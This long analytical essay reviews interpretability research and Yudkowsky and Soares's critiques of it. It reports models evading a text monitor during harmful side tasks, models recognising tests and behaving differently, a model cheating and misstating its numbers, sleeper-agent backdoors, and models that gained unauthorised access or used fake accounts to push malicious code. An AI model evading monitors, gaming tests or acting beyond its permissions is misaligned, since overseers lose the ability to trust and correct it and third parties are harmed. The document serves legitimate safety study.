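A superintelligence might learn how its makers' tools worked and find ways of thinking that would make them give wrong readings. Researchers cannot test this directly, but they can test a stronger model against a weaker monitor that reads text. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor detecting it. Anthropic used the older Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor and searched for the instructions that made each model stealthiest. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16 to 17 per cent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and in about 25 per cent when it could not. It wrote very little reasoning, so the monitor had little to read, and it did just as well with none. The earlier Mythos Preview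 did about as well, so the more capable model was not stealthier in this comparison.

### Alien concepts and shared ones

Even an AI that hides nothing might be impossible to understand. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and does not build its thoughts from human concepts. He thought this was very likely true even of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and that its thoughts would not translate well into human ones.

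Some evidence supports Wentworth's conjecture that different minds tend to divide up the world in similar ways. Image-recognition networks with different designs often develop similar detectors for edges and curves. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. They gave the image networks pictures and the text networks the matching captions, then checked which items each network represented as close together. Language models that were better at their own task arranged the items more like the vision models did. Huh's team proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. The agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would mean that every item had the same nearest neighbours in both networks. The researchers left open whether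 the gap was noise or real disagreement.

Natural language autoencoders provide a more direct test of whether an AI's thoughts can be translated into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to get short English descriptions of a model's activations, then rebuilt most of the variation in the activations from those descriptions. That would be surprising if the content were utterly alien. Some of this success comes from describing the text the model has just read, which is human to begin with, and the part the descriptions leave out could contain concepts with no English equivalent. Still, Yudkowsky's claim looks too strong for today's language models.

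Successors to today's language models may rely less on human concepts. Language models begin by learning to predict human writing, so picking up human concepts helps them. AlphaZero learned without any human games, and Yudkowsky notes that it surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. An AI that learned science mainly from its own experiments could also develop concepts that people have never needed. Even if different networks converge on similar concepts, two superintelligences might share concepts for which people have no words.

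### The first critical try

Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that even if researchers solved these problems and had a theory of AI minds that correctly predicted everything they saw in the laboratory, they would still be taking a large risk the first time they relied on it. He imagines people who are considering making Bob dictator of their country and first make him mock dictator of their town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or take the job away. He has never been able to order the army to intimidate parliament, so they haven't seen whether he would.

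Interpretability seems to offer a way round this. Researchers with a good enough theory could predict the state an AI's mind would enter if it had a real chance to betray them. They could then produce a similar state in the laboratory, perhaps by feeding the AI false information about its situation, and see what it did. But only their theory would give them reason to think the artificial state resembled the real one. If the theory was wrong on this point, the experiment could still give a reassuring result.

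Soares compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which made superb predictions in a huge range of cases and would still ruin a mission to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. For an object of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$, Newton's theory gives a momentum of $mv$, while relativity gives

$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For a satellite in low orbit, moving at about 7.8 kilometres per second, the two answers differ by roughly three parts in ten billion. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the correct answer is 2.3 times Newton's. Engineers could launch satellites for centuries without noticing anything wrong, and more launches would not help them, because the error is negligible at the speeds they are testing.

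Newton's theory was enormously successful, and the only signs that it was wrong were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. It is still good enough for satellites, and Soares concludes that people should similarly ask as little as possible of the first dangerous AI. He also calls the worry that a well-tested theory could still fail something of a luxury, since nobody is close to a theory that predicts all the laboratory data.

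Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to deliberately look more aligned than it is. He guesses, from ignorance, that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear later than this one, assuming it is typical in how early it appears. If the conduct of recent models under test counts as an early form of this problem, his reasoning implies that about half of the others are still to come. Researchers could try to produce those problems early, in safer systems, but they would have to predict the problems, succeed in creating them, and find solutions that also worked on a superintelligence.

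One reply is that developers can make AI more capable in small steps and use their tools at each one, so that every new model differs only a little from one they have already examined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on similar reasoning. It cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report also lists limitations of its argument, including that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

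Small steps would help if the main danger were that tools gradually became less accurate, because researchers could notice the decline and repair the tools. Small steps would help less with Bob's problem, because an AI could be only slightly more capable than its predecessor and still be the first that would succeed if it attempted a takeover.

### How far deception probes transfer

Researchers can at least test whether a detector built in one setting works in another. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers did this with their sleeper agents, the models with a planted trigger for writing vulnerable code. They built a probe by comparing the models' activations when answering yes and no to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe predicted with high accuracy when a model would misbehave, although the researchers had built it without examples of the trigger or the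 vulnerable code.

In 2025 Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, mostly with very simple examples of honest and dishonest answers. The researchers then tested them in more realistic scenarios, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. They measured accuracy by the chance that the probe would give a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

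$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{deceptive}} > s_{\text{honest}})$$

The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999, where guessing would score 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

Apollo's researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. Suppose a company's model gives a million responses a day, and ten of them are seriously deceptive. The probe would probably catch nine or ten of those, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

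These results are some evidence against Soares's argument. A probe trained on simple lies also recognised concealed insider trading, so today's models seem to represent something that many kinds of deception have in common. But in all these tests the model had the relevant facts and produced a falsehood or a planted fault that people could easily identify. Researchers can't yet label examples of the kind Soares describes, where no single step is deceptive, so they can't measure how many a probe would miss. Neel Nanda and two colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers can't confidently label enough examples even of ordinary strategic deception.

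Anthropic has also used such detectors while training a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the model's system card, Anthropic's researchers found sparse autoencoder features for deception, cheating, distress and awareness of being tested, and used them to scan samples of the model's transcripts.

### Models that recognise tests

Bob's good behaviour in the town would be even less informative if he knew the arrangement was a trial. Language models can now often detect that they are being tested. After Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found further examples of this in most of its leading models. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. In the June 2026 system card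 for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always mention. Its activations also indicated that it recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them.

In one test, Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and encouraging them to see friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to an exercise that someone was scoring. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, though. In other tests, Mythos 5.1 seemed to detect that it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, and it complied anyway.

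Anthropic now estimates how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in November 2026, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

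That omission makes the 43 per cent hard to interpret. Suppose that a model always behaves well when awareness affects its choices, and that without this awareness it would misbehave equally often in every kind of test. If $m$ is the rate of misbehaviour in the audit and $s$ is the share of tests affected, the rate without awareness would be

$$\frac{m}{1-s}$$

With $s = 0.43$, this is about 1.75 times the measured rate, a fairly modest correction. But a model might recognise exactly the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. The audit could then find no misbehaviour even if the rate without awareness was as high as 43 per cent.

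Researchers can estimate the effect by changing what the model believes. One way is to suppress the internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes Anthropic doing the same with Mythos Preview. A cruder method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on two models that Anthropic had released for general use. In an environment that offered an easy way to cheat, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of attempts, and in 53 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 per cent to 7 per cent.

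The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 was also harder to catch. It claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and this was convincing enough that the experimenter at first suspected that the grading software was raising false alarms.

These findings give Soares's argument about the mock dictator some empirical support. At least one current model seems to behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it, so good behaviour in the laboratory is weaker evidence. Interpretability partly makes up for this, because researchers can now detect the awareness and sometimes remove it. They could do the same to a stronger AI, but removing its suspicion would not give it a real opportunity to take over. If it was clever enough, it could check whether it had one.

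### When the test is real

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

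A worse incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

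Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have improved because of better training, or they may have recognised the test. Improvement from training might carry over to situations where the models could do real harm, but if they behaved well because they recognised the test, their behaviour gives no reason to expect the same there. Both explanations predict the same test results, so to tell them apart researchers need evidence from inside the models or tests that the models cannot recognise.

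## Could success in interpretability bring dangerous AI sooner?

Researchers need better tools to tell whether a model is well behaved or is behaving well only because it has detected a test. Soares wants them to have such tools, but he worries that what they learn about how models work will also help developers make models more capable. This concern grows as interpretability research succeeds, unlike the objection that the research reveals too little about models.

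### Why capability gains might come first

Soares explains his reasoning under the first obstacle in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He thinks most complicated systems work for reasons that would horrify anyone who looked closely. For example, a large program can seem to run smoothly even though its code contains decades of hacks. If a trained network is a similar mess, it probably wastes effort, makes avoidable errors and sometimes works against itself. Untangling it to aim it better will also make the AI reach accurate conclusions faster and more reliably.

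That alone would mean only that progress in capability and alignment comes together. Soares also guesses that the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment, because it is easier to see that an AI is doing something stupid. Researchers might find, for example, that a model repeats the same calculation in three different layers. They could see immediately that this was wasteful, remove two of the copies and check the result with an ordinary performance test. They have no comparable test for whether the model has the right aims. Alignment would then always lag behind, because each time researchers learned something about aiming an AI, someone could use it to build a stronger one.

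Soares allows one exception, for an AI that already corrects its own flaws and improves its own architecture. Researchers who studied a snapshot of such a system might find little left to improve, yet still see that it was pursuing the wrong goals. But he predicts that by then the AI would be about to kill everyone.

Other researchers share his view that the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) includes the opinion of Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher. He thought that alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that is about as good as GPT-2, a 2019 model. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because people had found current architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork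 and those architectures were unlikely to be near the limit of what the hardware allowed. A commenter on the post compared the difficulty to that of neatly dividing quantum mechanics into a part for building reactors and a part for building bombs.

Soares qualified his warning in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He thought that stopping people from publishing research directly about capabilities was much more important, and that anyone who wanted AI insights kept quiet should start there. He accepted that secrecy has real drawbacks and would hinder a field he wanted to grow. He also accepted that open publication could in principle bring powerful AI closer and still improve humanity's chances, though he suspected it would not in practice. He offered no good solution and left researchers to weigh the benefits and harms.

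In his essay on AI as a science, Soares gives another reason to doubt that the effect would be large. He expects that building bigger networks and training them on more data will remain the fastest route to more powerful AI, and this route reveals little about how the AI works. If he is right, interpretability could improve capabilities before it improves alignment and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, because the order of the gains matters only if they are large.

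One commenter on the essay questioned whether the order is even bad, citing the Wright brothers, who are sometimes described as having solved control before they added power. According to the commenter, the brothers first worked hard at making gliders fly well, and compiled their own aerodynamic data after finding that much of the published data was wrong. They then solved control quickly because they had a glider capable enough to practise on. Soares agrees that alignment will be much easier to study once AGI exists, but points out that destroying the world will also be much easier.

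### How much lost time would be worth it

The trade-off is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that interpretability would raise the chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points, and that each month by which it brings dangerous AI closer lowers that chance by half a point, because there is less time for other safety work and for governments to act. If it costs $t$ months, the change in the chance of a good outcome is

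$$\Delta P = 3 - 0.5\,t$$

Interpretability has a net benefit of 2 points if it brings dangerous AI two months sooner, no net effect at six months, and a net harm of 2 points at ten months.

This assumes the safety benefit arrives in time. If it does so with probability $q$, the sum becomes $3q - 0.5t$. When $q$ is one in three, interpretability breaks even at only two months. Soares's prediction about the order of gains amounts to a prediction that $q$ is low, since developers would get the capability gains whether or not the alignment gains came.

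Time that would have been lost anyway should not count towards $t$. If a discovery makes training cheaper, but another laboratory would have found the same trick by trial and error four months later, the discovery accounts for at most four months of lost time.

A reader of Soares's 2023 post judged a similar trade worthwhile. The reader imagined that after five years, AI would be six months more advanced than otherwise, but every developer would routinely use standard software to look inside their models. With the numbers above, the gain and loss would cancel out exactly, so someone who prefers that future must think the tools add more than 3 points or that each lost month subtracts less than half a point. Nobody can measure those values, but past cases give some idea of how much interpretability has sped up AI so far.

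### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

The cases people usually cite stem from research on *induction heads*, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2022. Induction heads are components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Anna Kovacs" and later reaches "Anna" again, an induction head finds what followed "Anna" the first time and makes "Kovacs" more likely.

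In December 2022, researchers presented H3, an architecture meant to replace most of the attention in a language model. Attention compares each word with every earlier word, so the computation for a text of $n$ words grows in proportion to $n^2$. A *state space model* instead updates a running summary as it reads, and its computation grows in proportion to $n \log n$. Such models had been worse at language, and the researchers used small tests based on the induction-head work to find out why. In one test, the model had to repeat what had followed a particular symbol earlier on. In another, it had to recall which symbols had appeared in pairs. Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed H3 to pass these tests. In 2023, Hyena built on H3 and also drew on the induction-head work.

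For a text of 65,536 words, $n^2$ is about 4,000 times $n \log_2 n$, so the potential reduction in computation was large. The advantage on real hardware is much smaller, because chips compute attention very efficiently, but Hyena's layers were still about 100 times faster than optimised attention at that length.

Hobbhahn and Chan confirmed with the researchers behind two such capability papers that the induction-head work had been a core motivation. H3 was one of the reasons they wrote their post. Interpretability's role was limited, though. It provided a good test of what state space models lacked, but other researchers had been developing those models for years before anyone described an induction head. Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced attention in the leading language models, but their descendants have been more successful. Mamba, released in late 2023, adapted H3's design, and Nvidia replaced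 most attention layers with Mamba layers in its 2025 Nemotron-H models. Interpretability may therefore have sped up one useful line of work slightly, but that is a much smaller effect than bringing dangerous AI six months closer.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, thinks people underestimate how often interpretability has improved models. Potts (2025) lists examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, starting with image recognition in 2013. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to visualize what each layer of a network responded to. The pictures revealed faults in the early layers of the best network of the time. Zeiler and Fergus changed its design to correct them, and the resulting network set a record.

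Another of Potts's examples concerns vision transformers, which divide a picture into small patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Researchers noticed unusually large activations in patches of plain background. The networks seemed to be using these patches to store information about the whole picture, and losing what the patches had contained. The researchers added a few blank slots, called *register tokens*, for the networks to use instead, and performance improved. This matches almost exactly Soares's prediction that somebody would look inside a model, find a hack and get a better model by tidying it up.

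Potts could not point to a comparable success in safety. He noted that OpenAI had dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy without, as far as the public knew, finding a circuit responsible. He considered this the most serious sceptical argument against his field, and he advised interpretability researchers to achieve more concrete improvements in models and to diversify away from safety. So in August 2025 a supporter of the field could list many gains in performance but none in safety, and Soares had expected the performance gains to come first.

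The comparison has since become less one-sided. Anthropic has used interpretability to expose misbehaviour that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hiding in tests, and to trace Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian answers to faulty training data. Soares would probably call these successes shallow, and none of them shows how to align a superintelligence. But most of the capability gains were also modest.

Potts also uses the word *interpretability* broadly enough to include the informal analysis behind most major innovations, such as the studies that led to better ways for language models to represent each word's position in a text. By that definition, interpretability has contributed enormously to capabilities, but it covers so much ordinary engineering that secrecy among safety researchers would barely affect that work. Soares's warning makes more sense for the narrower field that tries to explain what particular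 parts of a network do.

A clearer example of that kind comes from researchers at Tianjin University and Alibaba, the company that makes the Qwen models. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, used sparse autoencoders to choose training data. For mathematics, they looked for features that were active in most of a small set of problems, for instance in at least 80 per cent. They then amplified each of these features in turn and kept the ones that most improved the model's answers. Finally, they gave each example $x$ in a pool of 93,700 a score,

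$$S(x) = \sum_{f} a_f(x)$$

where $a_f(x)$ is how strongly the example activates feature $f$ and the sum covers only the features they had kept. They fine-tuned models on the half of the pool with the highest scores and tested them on 500 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All the data | Random half | Half chosen by features |
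|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 61.1 |

The smallest model improved by 17.4 per cent compared with training on all the data. For Qwen3-8B, the best model to begin with, the gain was 0.4 per cent, or one or two problems out of 500. The method still halved the training data without any loss, but the pattern gives little reason to expect large gains in frontier models, which are far stronger than these. In translation, the gain also shrank, from 3.4 per cent for Gemma to 0.4 per cent for Qwen.

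The experiment does show how interpretability tools spread. For Gemma, Shi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released. The team meant to help other researchers, including people working on safety, but anyone could use the autoencoders to make a model better at mathematics.

Other uses improve safety and performance together. Reducing hallucinations, as Goodfire did with its probes, makes a model both more honest and easier to sell. Bad data or an unwanted habit may lower a model's scores and also make it misbehave, so a good debugging tool will often help with both problems.

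Some interpretability research has the opposite effect. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, pointed out that techniques for making networks easier to understand usually make them perform worse. For example, no company would train sparse circuits to get ahead, because they need so much more computation. Goodfire's finding that only a few neurons matter much at any moment is harder to classify. It helps anyone trying to understand a language model, but it also suggests there may be ways to run one with less computation.

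### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability could speed up capabilities. It could directly produce a better design, which they had not yet seen happen. It could inspire other people's work, as with H3. Or it could shorten each round of trial and error, because a developer who can check whether a model has learned a concept does not have to wait for a full set of tests. They expected tools to become more dangerous roughly in proportion to their usefulness for alignment. If so, the field may have been harmless up to 2023 only because its tools did not yet work very well.

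They also warn that a few discoveries account for most of the impact, so a history of safe publication is weak evidence that future papers will be safe. If one paper in 200 brought dangerous AI a year closer, a researcher who published 50 papers would still have a 78 per cent chance of having done no such harm. A breakthrough in understanding how networks pack many concepts into few neurons might make language models much easier to read, and might also cut the cost of running them by a factor of ten.

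Hobbhahn and Chan proposed matching the audience to the risk. A researcher can share a result privately with a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, release it as a paper, or present it at a large conference where most people want to improve performance. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a new probe or another example of a known kind of circuit was fairly safe to share, but that a fundamental insight into how networks learn needed more care because it couldn't be taken back. They also wanted researchers to keep some tests for deception private, in case companies trained against the published ones.

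Neel Nanda mostly disagreed with this emphasis. He thought that what researchers choose to work on matters more than what they publish, and that a project that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. He asked researchers to consider whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, but thought that trying to predict indirect effects was paralysing. He wanted a large, open field that included academics who were enthusiastic about more capable AI.

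Secrecy could also make the tools worse. The reader who was willing to accept a six-month speed-up compared interpretability to the software libraries on which machine learning depends. Those libraries became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small corrections. If interpretability advances mainly in this way, secrecy would do it a great deal of harm. The harm would be smaller if progress depended on one big insight that a small group could find and keep. Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that if the researchers who worry most about alignment keep their results private or stop work, the people who build the most powerful systems will tend to be those who worry least.

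The private network that Soares proposed depends on its members' promise not to use their understanding to advance AI. Most interpretability researchers have made no such promise, and many work for companies that build frontier models. In the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant argued that Anthropic's interpretability team must feel some pressure to produce work that helps the rest of the company. Others replied that the team probably chose its own research. Even if it did, keeping its results inside Anthropic would hide them from competitors but not from colleagues who work on capabilities.

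Some interpretability topics may be riskier than others. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, think studying an AI's values is much safer than studying its plans, because developers could use what they learn about its plans to improve its planning. They are also much more worried about tools that make AI understandable to other AIs than about tools for people, since an AI that could interpret itself could improve itself more easily. Their example of AI interpreting AI is OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2.

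### Comparison with other causes of faster progress

Since November 2026 it has been possible to compare interpretability with a much larger influence on the pace of AI development, the help that AI gives to AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

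The estimate is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

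Tadepalli borrows a simple model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour $L$ and the compute available for experiments $C$:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

Suppose interpretability let researchers skip one experiment in ten because they could already predict the result. This would be like having 11 per cent more compute, which in the same model would make software progress roughly 5 per cent faster. Developers would gain about two and a half weeks of progress a year, whereas doubling the overall pace would gain them a full year. In the break-even calculation, the harm from gaining those two and a half weeks is less than 0.3 points a year, against a possible benefit of 3.

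These figures support the objection that interpretability contributes little to AI progress compared with other sources. They would not apply to the kind of breakthrough Bushnaq had in mind, which might greatly improve the architecture. But a researcher deciding whether to publish an ordinary interpretability result in 2026 has much less reason to worry about bringing dangerous AI sooner than about whether the result will be useful soon enough.

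Faster AI research could also make interpretability more valuable for improving capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may need to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of research. If researchers can produce ideas ten times as fast, computing power for testing them becomes scarcer, and anything that helps researchers choose the right experiments becomes more valuable. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post reported a similar argument that as models became too expensive to improve by tinkering, developers would start looking for insights elsewhere, and interpretability was an obvious place to look.

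AI systems can now do some of this work, including interpretability investigations of other models. An AI that can both do research and interpret neural networks is close to what Mckernon and Shovelain feared. Treating interpretability and automated research as separate causes of progress may therefore understate interpretability's future risk, even if the separation is accurate today.

Companies have also begun to keep sensitive insights to themselves, although not in the way Soares hoped. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may well slow its competitors, but Anthropic can still use what it withheld to build its next model.

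METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI fully takes over its own improvement. If progress is that fast, each insight saves developers fewer months, so $t$ is smaller. But interpretability also has fewer months to mature, so $q$ falls too. A research programme that needs five more years at the old pace could be too late even if none of its discoveries helped anyone build a more capable AI.

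## Which kinds of interpretability does the critique target, and which does it say could help?

Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments each apply to some kinds of interpretability much more than to others, and the objections to a tool can depend on how people use it. Soares's warning about capabilities applies mainly to research that explains how models work. A probe that flags deception would do little to help a developer build a stronger model, but Yudkowsky objects to training a model against the probe's output.

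In the table, "strength" means how far the objection, if correct, would stop that kind of work from making a superintelligence safe. "Stated" marks a view Yudkowsky or Soares has expressed about that kind of work, and "inferred" marks one that follows from their more general arguments.

| Tool or use | Main objection | Strength | What they concede | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualising parts of a network | The pictures reveal too little of the computation | Strong | The field has had real triumphs | Stated for attention plots, inferred for newer pictures |
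| Probes for bad thoughts | They may fail on a more capable AI, and an alarm is not a repair | Strong against a guarantee, weaker against a warning | Knowing what AIs think would help alignment research enormously | Stated on repair, partly inferred on failure |
| Detectors used in training | Training favours bad thoughts that the detector misses | Very strong | Training also favours some better thoughts | Stated |
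| Reading the chain of thought | A capable AI can write misleading reasoning | Strong | MIRI once offered prizes for data to train models with visible thoughts | Inferred |
| Editing and steering | Reading a mind does not show how to arrange it | Strong | Yudkowsky applauded the Transluce repair | Stated |
| Full reverse-engineering | It may improve capabilities first | Moderate, because it concerns timing | It could help to found a science of artificial minds | Stated |
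| A general theory of artificial minds | It may improve capabilities first, and could fail on the first critical try | Moderate | Without one, the prospects for alignment look dim | Stated |
| Readings as evidence for stopping | People may ignore them, and rivals may carry on | Weak, if everyone stops | Learning when and why not to scale up an AI is an important step | Stated |

Their objections generally get weaker as the aim of interpretability shifts from catching particular thoughts to understanding minds. The chain-of-thought row relies the most on inference, because it applies Yudkowsky's general distrust of an AI's outputs to a kind of output that hardly existed when he wrote *AGI Ruin*.

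### The billion-dollar recommendation

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall telling a major philanthropic foundation about a decade earlier that it should absolutely spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could work out how. The foundation didn't spend the money, and they would still give the same advice.

A billion dollars would have been an enormous sum for the field. They guess that interpretability gets 0.01 per cent as much money as work on making AI more capable. If that work cost $300 billion a year, interpretability would get $30 million a year, and a billion dollars would pay for about 33 years of research.

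Their reasons were partly practical. Outsiders could expand interpretability much more easily than MIRI's own research, because established scientists could move into it if somebody paid them. Grantmakers could also judge its results more easily. Yudkowsky and Soares think foundations are bad at funding unconventional scientists and tend to give the money to people who have learned to seem just unusual enough. Interpretability avoided this problem because people with ordinary credentials could do it well.

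Soares's praise for interpretability research in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* has a similar limit. He ranks the research only against other work that many people could do step by step, though he expects it to need vision and genius too. So he could consistently think it is the best use of a billion dollars and still expect it to fall short.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

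Soares also gave some credit to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for its work on this problem, which it calls *eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC introduced the problem in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video still looks fine, but the AI may know that the diamond is gone.

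Suppose researchers train a second component, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" They can reward correct answers only in cases where they know the truth. An honest reporter would translate what the AI knows, while another kind would predict what a person watching the video would believe. For every training example $x$ that people label correctly,

$$R_{\text{honest}}(x) = R_{\text{human}}(x)$$

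so both reporters get the same score. They give different answers only when something has fooled the people, which is when an honest report matters most. ARC wanted a method that would produce the honest reporter even in the worst case, however awkwardly the AI happened to represent the world.

In his 2023 exchange with Mark Xu, Soares said that he had not meant his essay on deception as a criticism of this research, though he found the approach odd. Nobody has found a worst-case solution, but he thought that one would teach researchers something about deceptiveness, and that this was greatly to ARC's credit.

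### How much understanding Soares would accept

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares calls interpretability an important "foundation stone" that may help people build a science of artificial minds. To explain what such a science would have to achieve, he imagines a world where progress in capabilities has halted and everyone agrees to understand existing AIs fully before building stronger ones.

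Researchers would prove their understanding partly by writing small programs by hand that do some of what AIs have learned to do but nobody previously knew how to program. They would also predict strange failures and weaknesses instead of finding them by trial and error. Eventually, several teams with these abilities would have competing theories of how AI minds would work if scaled up further.

The programming test would catch researchers who had found only a correlation. Someone can find a feature that is active in sarcastic text without knowing how the model recognises sarcasm, but they can't write a program to do the same thing without knowing the steps. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reached this level of understanding for a tiny network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with $p$ hours. The network turned numbers into angles, then scored each possible answer $c$ to the sum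 $a + b$ by combining terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

for a few whole numbers $k$. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer. Anyone could now write this procedure by hand, but people already knew how to add, so it doesn't satisfy Soares's condition that the program be new. Nobody can yet write a program by hand that converses like a language model.

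Most of the field's well-known successes would not pass the prediction test either, because researchers explained the failures only after people had seen them. Internet users noticed that models made mistakes with the number 9.11 before Transluce found out why, and Anthropic saw Claude answer in Russian before it traced the cause. To pass, a team would have had to study a model's internals and announce beforehand that the model would make mistakes with numbers that look like dates.

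Regulators could compare the predictions of rival theories. One theory might predict that a slightly larger model would begin hiding its errors, and another that it would not. Regulators could listen to the scientific consensus and license a team to build the larger model if the team's theory gave good reason to think this would not be catastrophic. The result would then count against one of the theories. Soares isn't thrilled about trusting a bureaucracy with such decisions, but he thinks a civilisation could perhaps survive it. A licence would cover only the next step, and the theory would still have to work on the first critical try.

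### Telling real solutions from false ones

Soares sets the standard this high because he thinks regulators could not otherwise tell real solutions from false ones. He expects one company to tell them that its AI rarely says bad words, and another to say that, according to its tests, its AI can't yet deceive people. He also expects proposals to have a bureaucracy of AIs solve alignment, or to give AIs incentives to report each other's betrayals. No mature theory connects these claims to what a much stronger AI would do, so a regulator has no good way to rank them.

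Social pressure makes the choice harder, because the people who want to move fastest have money, power and status. A regulator who keeps refusing them may be unable to name the insight they lack. Soares adds that the options on offer hardly include the answers people could survive, such as admitting that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems.

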